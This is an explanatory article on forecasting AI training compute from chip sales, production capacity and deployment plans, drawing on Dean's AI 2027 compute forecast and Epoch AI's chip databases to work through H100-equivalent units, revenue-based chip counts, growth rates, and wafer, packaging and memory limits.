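# Forecasting AI training compute one to three years ahead from chip shipments and deployment plans

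## What is being forecast and in what units

AI companies train and run their models on specialised processors, and the number and speed of those processors limit how large a model a company can build and how many people can use it. "Compute" means either computing power or the arithmetic it performs. A compute forecast estimates how much of this hardware will exist at a future date, how much of it one company will control, and how much arithmetic that company could use to train a single model. Forecasts one to three years ahead rely mainly on chip sales, factory expansion plans, data centres under construction and companies' stated deployment plans.

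*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives the hardware estimates behind AI 2027, with numbers for each step. AI 2027 is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes open databases of chip sales and data centres that readers can use to check many of Dean's numbers.

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers over a very large number of examples to improve its output. It is a large, finite job, so forecasters measure it by the total amount of arithmetic. Inference is running the trained model to produce output. Every question a user asks requires more computation, so the relevant quantity for inference is how much hardware is available at any moment.

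Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs per second. Dean estimates that OpenAI's main training run of 2024 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which he equates to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips working for four months.

### Four quantities that share a name

A news story about "AI compute" may refer to any of four things. Shipments are the computing power that chip makers sell or deliver in a period. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the processors it makes with Google, with the combined power of 2 million H100s. Shipments are a flow, like a month's car sales, and one period's figure is not enough to work out the total computing power in use.

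The stock is all chips shipped to date, minus those that owners have retired. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Some of those chips were not yet running, because a delivered chip still needs a building, power and installation. Operating capacity at that date was about 16 million H100-equivalents if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. Retirements matter less than installation delays, and Epoch AI does not subtract them, reasoning that sales have grown so fast that old chips make up little of the total.

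One developer's capacity is the part of the operating total that a single AI company can use, whether it owns or rents the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives OpenAI 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Chip ownership is a poor guide to this capacity because cloud companies own virtually all the chips OpenAI uses. Google owned around a quarter of the world's stock but probably gave less than half of its chips to its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.

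Unlike the others, the last quantity, the FLOP in one training run, depends on time as well as hardware. The largest known run in Epoch AI's overview of its findings is that of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Larger runs may exist, because data on the leading companies' unpublished models have been thin since early 2025. OpenAI's end-2025 hardware, running for a year at 30% of its rated 16-bit speed, would perform about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP, enough for more than thirty runs of Grok 4's size. Anyone who estimates the training compute of a company's next model from its total chip count will therefore overshoot badly, unless the company gives most of its hardware to one run.

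### The H100-equivalent

Chip counts are a misleading measure of computing power because chips differ so much in speed. Epoch AI estimates that about 416,000 of Google's TPU v5e chips shipped in the first quarter of 2024, compared with about 551,000 of Nvidia's H100s and closely related H200s. It estimates that the Google chips together had the computing power of only 83,000 H100s.

The H100-equivalent (H100e) solves this by expressing every chip as a multiple of one H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. There are two ways to calculate the multiple. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion a second. An 8-bit operation uses values stored in eight binary digits. Using fewer bits per value increases speed but reduces precision.

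Dean instead uses total processing performance, a measure from US export controls that multiplies trillions of operations per second by their bit width. He scores the H100 at about 15,800, which agrees with Epoch's reference speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second (1,979 × 8 = 15,832).

The two methods always agree for the H100, which counts as one on either. They agree for other chips as long as speed doubles whenever the bit width halves, because speed times bit width then stays constant. For Nvidia's next generation, they nearly agree. Dean lists the B200 at 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, against 10^15 for the H100, a ratio of 2.5. Epoch AI counts the GB200, the version of that chip sold in larger systems, as 2.53 H100e based on its 8-bit speed.

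The two methods give different results for a chip whose 4-bit speed is more than double its 8-bit speed. Suppose a new chip matched the GB200 at 8 bits but ran three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. Epoch's count would stay at 2.53 H100e. The export rules take the highest score across all number formats, so total processing performance would give 2.53 × 3/2, or about 3.8. Dean's projections for Nvidia chips use 16-bit speeds, which avoids the problem, but a forecaster who took a stock from one method and a conversion rate from the other could be off by 50% for such chips.

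For some chips, conflicting published specifications are a bigger problem than the choice of method. Epoch AI rates the Siyuan 590, an AI chip from the Chinese company Cambricon, at 0.26 H100e based on a reported 8-bit speed. A separately reported total processing performance of 4,493 implies 0.28, and a reported 16-bit speed of 345 trillion operations a second implies 0.35. These reports cannot all be right if the chip's 8-bit speed is twice its 16-bit speed, as is usual. Cambricon sells so few chips that the discrepancy hardly affects the world total.

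The H100e also measures only arithmetic, so it is a rough unit for inference, though it is the right one for a training forecast. A chip producing text spends much of its time fetching data from memory, so two chips with the same H100e rating can serve very different numbers of users. Dean switches to memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, when he estimates how many copies of a model a company could run. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold.

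### The calculation as one chain

With these units, a forecast of the largest training run a developer could carry out is a single multiplication:

$$\text{training FLOP} = \text{stock} \times \text{developer's share} \times \text{fraction given to the run} \times \text{speed per H100e} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{seconds}$$

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that a real workload achieves; chips lose the rest waiting for data or for one another. The table gives the chain's values for Agent-1, a fictional model in the AI 2027 scenario, using Dean's numbers.

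| Factor | Value for Agent-1 | What informs it |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | 18 million H100e | Chip makers' revenue divided by estimated prices; production plans for future years |
| Developer's share | 9% | Disclosed electrical capacity, reported cloud bills, supply contracts |
| Fraction given to the run | 40% | Reported spending, and a good deal of guesswork |
| Speed per H100e | 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits | The manufacturer's specification |
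| Utilisation | 30% | Figures that some developers have published for past runs |
| Seconds | About 21 million (July 2025 to February 2026) | The length of past runs and the timing of releases |

The first three factors give 648,000 H100e used for the model. Multiplying by speed, utilisation and time gives 4.1 × 10^27 FLOP, which matches Dean's published figure of 4 × 10^27. Elsewhere in the same document he assumes 40% utilisation, which would raise the result to 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP.

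Multiplying reasonable inputs can still give a wrong forecast if the inputs assume different number formats. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, so the same chips running for the same number of months yield about twice the FLOP if the developer trains at 8 bits. A forecast of "10^28 FLOP" therefore means little unless the forecaster specifies the format.

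Another error is applying a share to a total it wasn't calculated from. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e is about 9% of all the chips sold by the end of 2025, 11% of those running if installation takes one quarter, and nearly 15% if it takes two. Each share is usable with its own total, but applying the 15% to chips sold would inflate the result by two-thirds.

The fraction of compute given to the training run has the least public evidence behind it. Dean calls his section on how companies divide their compute "a best guess not an informed forecast". His 40% covers all of a company's training work, but the calculation for Agent-1 assigns all of it to one model. A company that trained two large models at the same time would have less for each.

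Errors also compound when uncertain factors are multiplied. Epoch AI says that most of its intervals for chip sales span a factor of about 1.5 either side of the central estimate. If four factors in the chain were each that uncertain, with independent errors, the result would be uncertain by a factor of about 2.25 either way. The inputs to a hardware forecast are therefore too uncertain to justify giving a training run's compute to two significant figures.

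### Extending the trend instead

A forecaster could instead extrapolate from past training runs, without using chip shipments or deployment plans. The compute used to train notable models has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). For leading language models, Epoch AI estimates growth of about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. If compute grew 4 to 6 times a year for two years from Grok 4's level, the result would be a training run of between 8 × 10^27 and 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP.

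This method needs none of the six factors, and it reflects choices that chip sales records don't show, such as how long companies are willing to let a run last. Its weakness is that it doesn't separate the sources of past growth. Part of the rise in training compute came from a growing world stock, and part came from leading developers taking a larger share of it, and that share cannot exceed 100%.

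In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's operating capacity and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production allows. A forecaster can see this limit in the chain, where the developer's share is one of the factors, but not in the extended trend line.

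Neither method, as described so far, allows for better algorithms, which let a developer reach the same performance with fewer FLOP.

### Why one to three years

The chain is most useful for periods when companies have already made many of the decisions that determine its inputs. Epoch AI assumes that a chip goes into service between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia books the sale. Much of the hardware that will be running in six months has therefore already left the factory.

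For later periods, the evidence comes more from commitments than from deliveries. In testimony, OpenAI president Greg Brockman put the company's compute budget for 2026 at $50 billion. OpenAI forecasts internally that its data centre capacity will grow from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Under their agreement, Anthropic and Amazon aim to bring one gigawatt of Amazon's Trainium chips online during 2026. Suppliers publish plans too. When Dean wrote in April 2025, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC had announced that it would expand advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, by 1.6 times a year through 2026. He could also project the speed of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which he expected to enter mass production late that year.

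The future stock is still uncertain. Sales have grown so quickly that the last two years of shipments make up most of the chips in existence, and if that continues, most of the stock two years from now has yet to be built. Companies can also miss their targets or cancel them. But a forecaster can at least ask whether a particular site has power, or whether a supplier has the packaging lines to fill an order.

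Ten years ahead, the chips have not been ordered or designed and the sites have not been chosen, so the forecaster has to rely on trends, which themselves become doubtful. Dean expects the supply of silicon wafers to slow the growth of chip production after 2027, from 1.65 times a year to about 1.25. Money is a harder limit. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. It also estimates that once the top developers can no longer gain share, keeping their compute growing fourfold each year would require spending to more than double annually. Seven doublings from the 2026 rate would take spending past today's entire world output.

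## Estimating the world's AI chips from sales records

The first factor in the chain is the world's stock of AI chips. Chip makers rarely publish how many chips they sell, but most publish their revenue every quarter, so forecasters use it to estimate the number of chips sold. Dean estimated his starting stock this way, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains a more detailed version for each major chip designer.

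### Dividing Nvidia's revenue by its prices

Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the computing power in Epoch AI's sales records, so the accuracy of the world total depends mostly on how well the method works for Nvidia. Each quarter, Nvidia reports its data centre revenue and separates "compute" from "networking", the cables and switches that connect chips. Compute revenue comes mostly from AI processors, which Nvidia calls GPUs, with a little from software and cloud rental. Epoch AI counts 95–99% of compute revenue as hardware.

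The next step is to split that revenue between chip models. Nvidia doesn't regularly publish this breakdown, but its remarks to investors provide much of it. It put sales of Blackwell, the generation after the H100, at $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025, and said that Blackwell made up nearly 70% of compute revenue in the following quarter. Dividing each model's revenue by its average price gives the number of chips, and multiplying that number by the model's H100e rating gives their total computing power.

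In fiscal 2025, which ran from February 2024 to January 2025, Nvidia had $102.3 billion of compute revenue. If 97% of that was hardware, hardware revenue was about $99 billion. Blackwell brought in $11 billion. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US rules on exports to China, brought in about 13% of the total. That leaves $75 billion for the H100 and H200, the main chips of the Hopper generation.

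| Chip | Revenue | Average price | Chips | H100e per chip | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75 billion | $28,200 | 2.66 million | 1 | 2.66 million H100e |
| H20 | $13 billion | $12,200 | 1.07 million | 0.15 | 0.16 million H100e |
| B200 (Blackwell) | $11 billion | $37,000 | 0.30 million | 2.53 | 0.75 million H100e |
| Total | $99 billion | | 4.03 million | | 3.57 million H100e |

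This version uses a single price for each chip, while Epoch AI works quarter by quarter with ranges. Epoch AI's figures for calendar 2024, which began and ended a month earlier than the year used here, add up to 3.3 million H100e for Nvidia. Much of the difference probably comes from January 2025, when Blackwell sales were climbing.

Blackwell accounted for 11% of the revenue in this calculation but 21% of the computing power. A dollar of Blackwell sales represents almost twice as much computing power as a dollar of Hopper sales, and more than five times as much as a dollar of H20 sales. So a forecaster could know Nvidia's revenue exactly and still get the computing power wrong by misjudging how that revenue was split among chip types.

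Chip prices are the other weak point in the estimate. In September 2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis put the price of an H100 at $20,000 to $23,000, while analysts cited by CNBC six months earlier put it at $25,000 to $40,000. Some reported prices are for the chip alone, and others are for its share of a complete server, which by one estimate costs 38% more than the chips inside it. Nvidia sells chips both ways, so Epoch AI uses a 2024 range of $25,000 to $32,000, somewhat above the reported prices for the chip alone. Across that range, the table's figure for Hopper chips would fall from 3.0 million at the lowest price to 2.3 million at the highest.

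### Nvidia's own count

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding China. His slide listed 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each GPU separately. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 8% too many and 15% too few. These errors partly cancel in H100e, where the model's total is about 10.7 million and Nvidia's is 11.6 million, a shortfall of around 7%.

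The Hopper result isn't independent of the disclosure, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 the team found a bug that had made its 2024 and 2025 prices too high. Fixing the bug raised the estimate above the number of Hoppers Nvidia appeared to have sold, so the team raised its price assumptions slightly, which left the total almost unchanged. The Blackwell count is a better test of the method.

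Huang also put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, but Epoch AI's split between generations implies about $126 billion. Moving $18 billion of that to Blackwell, at roughly $40,000 a chip, would account for the missing Blackwells and bring Hopper revenue closer to Huang's round number. But Nvidia's remarks about the split were fairly specific, so Blackwell prices may instead have been lower than assumed, or cheaper versions may have sold well. Either way, it seems reasonable to expect an error of 10–15% in the count of a single generation, even for the company with the best records.

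### Google's chips, through Broadcom's accounts

Google designs its own TPUs and buys them from Broadcom, so TPU sales can be estimated from Broadcom's revenue. In fiscal 2024, Broadcom reported $12.2 billion in "AI semiconductor" revenue, which covers custom processors for several customers as well as networking products. Broadcom has said that processors make up 65–70% of this revenue, or $8–8.5 billion. Meta disclosed spending about $1 billion with Broadcom that year, and Epoch AI attributes the remaining $7–7.5 billion to Google.

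TPUs have no published price, so the estimate adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then applies Broadcom's profit margin. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 / (1 − 0.6) = $2,500. Plausible margins range from 50% to 65%, which puts the price between $2,000 and $2,860. For the same revenue, a 50% margin implies over 40% more chips than a 65% margin.

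Estimates of computing power depend even more on which TPU version the factories were making. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its assumptions about Broadcom's margins and how quickly production switches from one TPU version to the next. These changes raised its estimates of TPU units by 5% and their total cost by 3%, but their computing power by 36%.

The estimate of 800,000 TPUs and 2 million H100e for the third quarter of 2026 comes from this line of work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* adds that units had risen about 65% in one quarter while computing power doubled, so the average TPU went from about 2.1 to 2.5 H100e. Broadcom's accounts allow a rough check. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reported that the company had AI semiconductor revenue of $16.7 billion in its fiscal third quarter. If processors were again 65–70% of that, Broadcom sold $10.9–11.7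 billion of them. Epoch AI's middle estimate for the seventh-generation TPU is $12,000 per chip, so 800,000 chips would cost $9.6 billion, or 82–88% of the processor revenue. That is believable, since analysts put Google's share at about 90% in 2025 and HSBC forecast 78% for 2026.

The check is rough, however, because Broadcom's fiscal quarter ended around the start of August and may not match the period of the estimate. Broadcom also has more customers to separate out than in 2024. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that the company had started shipping OpenAI's first chip and a new TPU, the 8i. In Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, chief executive Hock Tan described growing shipments of TPUs for Anthropic and custom chips for Meta. An analyst who missed part of the OpenAI or Meta revenue would count it as TPU revenue.

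### AMD, Amazon and Huawei

AMD combines its AI chips with ordinary server processors in its reported data centre revenue. It disclosed that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, so estimates for that year can start from a reported figure. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI could only estimate that AI chips made up 25–40% of the $3.24 billion in data centre revenue, or $0.8–1.3 billion.

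Amazon uses its Trainium chips in its own cloud, so there is no sales revenue from which to estimate their number. Epoch AI first estimated that there were 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, using satellite images and company statements about the data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic. In its January 2026 table, Epoch AI wrote that it was "relatively confident" of a total above 2 million. In February Amazon announced that just over 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI cut its figure to match. The cut removed 44% of the estimated Trainium2 chips, but only about 0.7 million H100e, less than 4% of the world total.

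For Huawei, Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates, which disagree. SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the older Ascend 910B and 653,000 of the faster 910C for 2025. The brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department put the total at 200,000, perhaps counting only chips that China had made without foreign parts. Epoch AI chose 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs, close to SemiAnalysis's figures. These come to 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval is probably too narrow, because Bernstein's numbers would come to about 390,000, well below it.

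The stated intervals are narrowest for established products and widest for new ones, as these examples from Epoch AI's model and its January 2026 table show.

| Designer | What the estimate covers | Central figure | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | H100 and H200, third quarter of 2024 | 791,000 chips | 676,000–930,000 |
| Google | TPU v6e, third quarter of 2025 | 729,000 chips | 563,000–921,000 |
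| Google | TPU v7, just entering production, same quarter | 51,000 chips | 24,000–78,000 |
| AMD | MI325X, first quarter of 2025 | 33,000 chips | 20,000–52,000 |
| Huawei | All Ascend chips, 2025 | 530,000 H100e | 450,000–620,000 |

The total leaves out smaller programmes, including Microsoft's and Meta's own chips. Epoch AI thinks these add up to less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

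Suppliers' output gives a separate check on the count. Every chip counted needs advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor. If the count were much too high, the chips would need more of both than the industry made. Epoch AI's *FAQ* puts the probability that the 2025 count exceeds what suppliers' output could support at about 0% for packaging and 5% for memory. A large overcount is therefore unlikely, but this check can't detect an undercount.

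### From chips sold to chips running

CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and had cut this to weeks by late that year. The full delay between sale and use can be longer, because Nvidia may book the revenue when it delivers to a server manufacturer, before the data centre's owner has received anything. Epoch AI's two figures for operating capacity at the end of 2025, 16 million and 12 million H100e, are its sales totals from one and two quarters earlier.

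The number of chips in service is far below the 20 million sold because sales are growing so fast. If the total sold triples every year, it grows by a factor of 3^(1/4), or 1.32, each quarter. With a one-quarter lag between sale and service, about 24% of all the chips ever sold are not yet in service. If the total only doubled each year, the same lag would leave 16% not yet in service.

A constant lag between sale and installation reduces operating capacity without changing its growth rate, but a lengthening lag also slows growth. If installation time rose from one quarter to two during a year in which cumulative sales tripled, operating capacity would grow only 2.3 times. A shortage of buildings or power could cause such a delay without any change in chip sales.

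Retirement has had much less effect so far. In Epoch AI's table, Nvidia and Google chips from 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100e. Scrapping all of them would have lowered the total at the end of 2025 by only 8%. Most are probably still working, since chips typically last three to six years.

Chip failures also require only a small correction while sales are growing fast. If sales triple every year, the average chip is less than a year old, and a failure rate of 5% a year (an invented figure) would have disabled only about 4% of all chips sold. If sales grew by 50% a year for long enough, the average chip would be older and the same failure rate would have disabled about 11%. Forecasters can ignore failures at present, but will need to account for them if sales growth slows.

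### Why growth in the stock trails growth in shipments

When growth in shipments slows, growth in the total stock of chips takes years to slow to the same rate. In the invented example below, the world starts with 13 chips, 9 of which makers shipped in the past year. Shipments triple once more and then double each year.

| Year | Shipments | Growth in shipments | Stock at year end | Growth in stock |
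|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | | 13 | |
| 1 | 27 | 3.0× | 40 | 3.1× |
| 2 | 54 | 2.0× | 94 | 2.4× |
| 3 | 108 | 2.0× | 202 | 2.1× |
| 4 | 216 | 2.0× | 418 | 2.1× |

The stock's growth rate depends on the ratio of new chips to existing ones. In year 2 there are 54 new chips and only 40 old ones, because the earlier tripling kept the old stock small relative to shipments. The stock therefore grows by a factor of 1 + 54/40, or 2.35. As the stock catches up, the ratio falls towards one, and the stock also approaches doubling each year.

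Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while the amount added that year was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. A forecaster who expects the stock to triple again is assuming that shipments will grow faster than they did in 2025.

### The two published doubling times

In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's AI computing capacity was growing 3.3 times a year, doubling every seven months. In October it reported 2.5 times a year, doubling every nine months. The figure fell mainly because the two estimates start at different dates, so the drop is not good evidence that growth slowed sharply during 2026.

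Both estimates measure the computing power sold per quarter, although the January article called this total capacity. The January estimate fits a trend from the start of 2022, so it includes 2023, when H100 sales rose steeply and quarterly additions grew about sixfold. The October estimate covers only the period since 2024.

The data behind the January estimate already showed the slower growth rate. Adding up every chip in Epoch AI's table gives sales of 0.92 million H100e in the first quarter of 2024 and 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025, the last complete quarter. Sales therefore grew by a factor of 4.2 in eighteen months, or about 2.6 per year. Comparing two quarters is cruder than fitting a trend to all of them, but the result is close to the October figure without using any data from 2026.

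The 90% interval on the January estimate, 2.7 to 4.1 times a year, reflects how far the quarterly totals scatter around a steady exponential trend. It doesn't account for errors in the chip counts or the possibility that the growth rate changed partway through.

The nine-month figure is better for forecasts starting now, because the 2023 surge began from a very low base and is unlikely to recur. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found no statistically significant evidence of this. A lull between products could also explain an apparent slowdown. Nvidia had begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had not booked revenue from it by the quarter that ended in July 2026.

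The choice of growth rate matters a great deal over two years. Quarterly sales grow about 11-fold in that time at 3.3 times a year (3.3²), and about 6-fold at 2.5 times a year. Total sales rose from 16 million H100e to 20 million in the last quarter of 2025, so that quarter's sales were roughly 4 million. Two years later, quarterly sales would be 44 million H100e at the faster rate and 25 million at the slower one.

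The stock would differ by less than sales would. Adding eight quarters of growing sales to the original 20 million gives about 173 million H100e at the faster rate (8.7 times the starting amount) and 123 million at the slower one (6.1 times). Multiplying the original stock by the factor of 11 would give 220 million, which is more than a quarter too high. Both projections assume that factories could make that many chips.

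### The newest total, and China's part of it

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative sales at more than 15 million H100e. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting the servers and buildings around them. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that release to 8 January 2026. At that point, the Nvidia records ran only through October 2025. The newest world total, which Epoch AI published in May 2026, is 20 million H100e at the end of 2025.

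If quarterly sales kept growing at 2.5 times a year from 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, the total would have reached about 39 million H100e by the end of September 2026. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, about 31 million of those would be running by then. This extrapolation is sensitive to the starting point. If sales in the last quarter of 2025 were really 5 million, the September total would be about 5 million higher.

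Sales records rarely show which country a chip ends up in, so Epoch AI uses customs records to work that out. It estimates that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself.

China's share looks smaller when estimated from sales data alone. Huawei's chips from 2024 and 2025 come to about 0.7 million H100e. The 1.5 million H20s that Nvidia sold add only 0.22 million, because an H20 is much slower than an H100. With Nvidia's earlier China models and Cambricon's chips, the total is about 1.1 million H100e, or 6% of the worldwide total sold by the end of 2025. The two percentages may cover different periods, and the sales estimate counts only models made for China, so it leaves out any standard chips that reach the country.

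Smuggling accounts for some of those. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the mismatch consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. If H100 servers cost about $35,000 per chip, $3 billion would buy around 86,000 H100e, less than 0.5% of the world total. Newer chips would give more computing power for the money, but this route alone is too small to explain the difference between 6% and 10%.

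## Projecting chip production from factories, packaging and memory

Sales records cover only chips that already exist, so a forecaster has to look at factories to estimate how many more will be made. Dean's production model for AI 2027 is a useful example because it is short enough to check by hand.

### Faster chips and more of them

Dean splits growth in chip output into two parts. Performance per unit of chip area grows by a factor of 1.35 a year, and the total area of AI chips that factories produce grows by a factor of 1.65 a year. Their product is 2.23, which he rounds to 2.25.

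The model uses silicon area instead of the number of chips because chips are getting bigger. Dean projected that Nvidia's Rubin would be six times as fast as the H100 but contain about 2.4 times as much silicon. A factory that switched from H100s to Rubins would therefore get 2.5 times the computing power from the same silicon. Over three years, that is about 1.35 times a year, in line with Epoch AI's historical trend. The sixfold figure is slightly high by Dean's own figures. He expected Rubin to be 2.4 times as fast as the B200, but the gains he lists (1.2 from a larger chip, 1.7 from a newer manufacturing process and 1.1 from everything else) multiply to only 2.24.

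| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Area produced, in H100-sized chips | 3M | 5.5M | 9M | 16M | 25M |
| Output, in H100e | 2M | 5M | 11M | 25M | 60M |
| Cumulative stock, in H100e | 4M | 8.5M | 18M | 40M | 100M |

Multiplying the first two rows gives each year's output, so output in 2025 is 1.22 × 9 million, or about 11 million H100e. The bottom row is roughly the previous year's stock plus the current year's output, although Dean's totals before 2027 are 6–8% lower than those sums.

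The 2027 column depends partly on the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI systems help to design specialised chips that year. Dean therefore raised performance per unit of area from 2.2 to 2.4. At 2.2, output would be 55 million H100e, so a forecaster who doubts that part of the scenario can subtract 5 million and keep the rest of the model.

### The scarcest input sets the output

A chip factory, or fab, prints processors onto discs of silicon called wafers. A packaging plant then joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which other companies make. A chip missing any of these inputs can't ship, so the smallest supply sets the total:

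$$\text{chips produced} = \min(\text{wafer limit},\ \text{packaging limit},\ \text{memory limit})$$

Suppose next year's wafer supply were enough for 30 million chips, packaging capacity for 25 million and memory supply for 20 million (invented numbers). The industry could finish only 20 million chips. Doubling the wafer supply would not raise output, and doubling the memory supply would raise it only to 25 million, because packaging would then be the limit.

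Dean expected packaging and memory to limit chip production through 2027, and he used the same reasoning for both. Production lines had grown about 2.5 times from 2023 to 2024, but suppliers planned growth of only about 1.6 times a year after that. He thought suppliers would beat those plans and double their lines every year. He divided this by 1.2 because newer products are harder to make, which gives growth of 2 / 1.2 = 1.67 times a year. The two adjustments nearly cancel, so his estimate is very close to the suppliers' plans.

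### Wafers

Dean estimates that TSMC makes the wafers for about 90% of AI chips, and that AI used at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced capacity in 2023. That capacity consists of the lines for its 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes (smaller numbers mean newer processes, which fit more circuitry into the same area). According to some reports, those lines were running at only 70% of capacity.

If AI's wafer use doubled every year until 2027, its share of TSMC's capacity would rise from 3% to 48% with fixed capacity, a little above Dean's 40% ceiling. But TSMC was adding about 15% to its capacity each year, which would reduce the share to 27%. AI chips had room to grow on any of these figures, and Dean expected wafer supply to slow production only after 2027.

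The 15% was reasonable at the time. I-Connect007's *SEMI Forecasts 69% Growth in Advanced Chipmaking Capacity Through 2028* covers a forecast from the chip industry's trade association that works out to 14% growth a year from 2024.

The spare capacity seems to have gone by late 2026. In TSMC's October earnings call, transcribed in Zhang (2026), *台积电法说会*, chief executive C.C. Wei said that the company had nearly 20 plants under construction and would more than double its annual capacity for 2-nanometre chips in 2027. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once that process reaches its target, but it has made an exception for the 3-nanometre process, which Dean expected Rubin to use. It is adding 3-nanometre plants in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan and converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work. A company with idle advanced lines would have little reason to do this, so wafers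 probably became scarce at least a year earlier than Dean expected, though they may still be less scarce than memory.

High-performance computing brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That category includes ordinary server processors and networking chips, so the figure isn't comparable with Dean's 40%. But such a high share means TSMC has less capacity left to take from other customers.

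Further ahead, the supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip, may limit chip production. The compute forecast for the Europe 2031 scenario draws on forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. It projects that annual growth in the world's AI compute will fall from about 2.2 times now to 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of EUV machines. It assumes there will be about 700 of them by 2031. If half of all EUV capacity went to AI, the hardware produced between 2026 and 2031 could draw 390–430 gigawatts. The scenario's world total at the end of that period is about 370 gigawatts. On these numbers, the EUV shortage would slow growth gradually over five years rather than stop it in 2027 or 2028.

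### Advanced packaging

A processor needs thousands of connections to its memory, more than an ordinary circuit board can carry. TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), provides these connections by placing the processor and memory side by side on an interposer, a thin layer that carries the wiring between them. The industry measures packaging capacity in interposer wafers per month.

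Most published numbers come from the trade press. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), citing a Taiwanese report, puts CoWoS capacity at about 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, attributes the 2027 figure to "market chatter". TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) adds Taiwanese analysts' estimates for Intel's competing process, EMIB-T, in CoWoS-equivalent wafers.

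| Wafers per month | End of 2026 | 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, CoWoS | 130,000 | 200,000 | 260,000 |
| Intel, EMIB-T equivalent | | 15,000–20,000 | 40,000–45,000 |
| Total at midpoints | 130,000 | 217,500 | 302,500 |
| Growth on the year before | | 1.67× | 1.39× |

TSMC's own capacity would grow by a factor of 1.54 in 2027, well short of the doubling that Dean assumed before his discount for difficulty. Including Intel raises the factor to 1.67, almost exactly his discounted figure. The table counts Intel's 2026 capacity as zero, which overstates growth a little. It also leaves out other packaging companies, such as Amkor and ASE, which are taking orders that TSMC can't fill.

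A year's output depends on average capacity during the year, so it lags behind new capacity. If the 2027 figures are for the end of that year, average capacity would be about 174,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 260,000 in 2028, and output would grow 1.5 times. If performance per unit of area also improved 1.35 times, the computing power of that output would roughly double in 2028. Dividing by Dean's discount of 1.2 would lower that growth to about 1.7 times.

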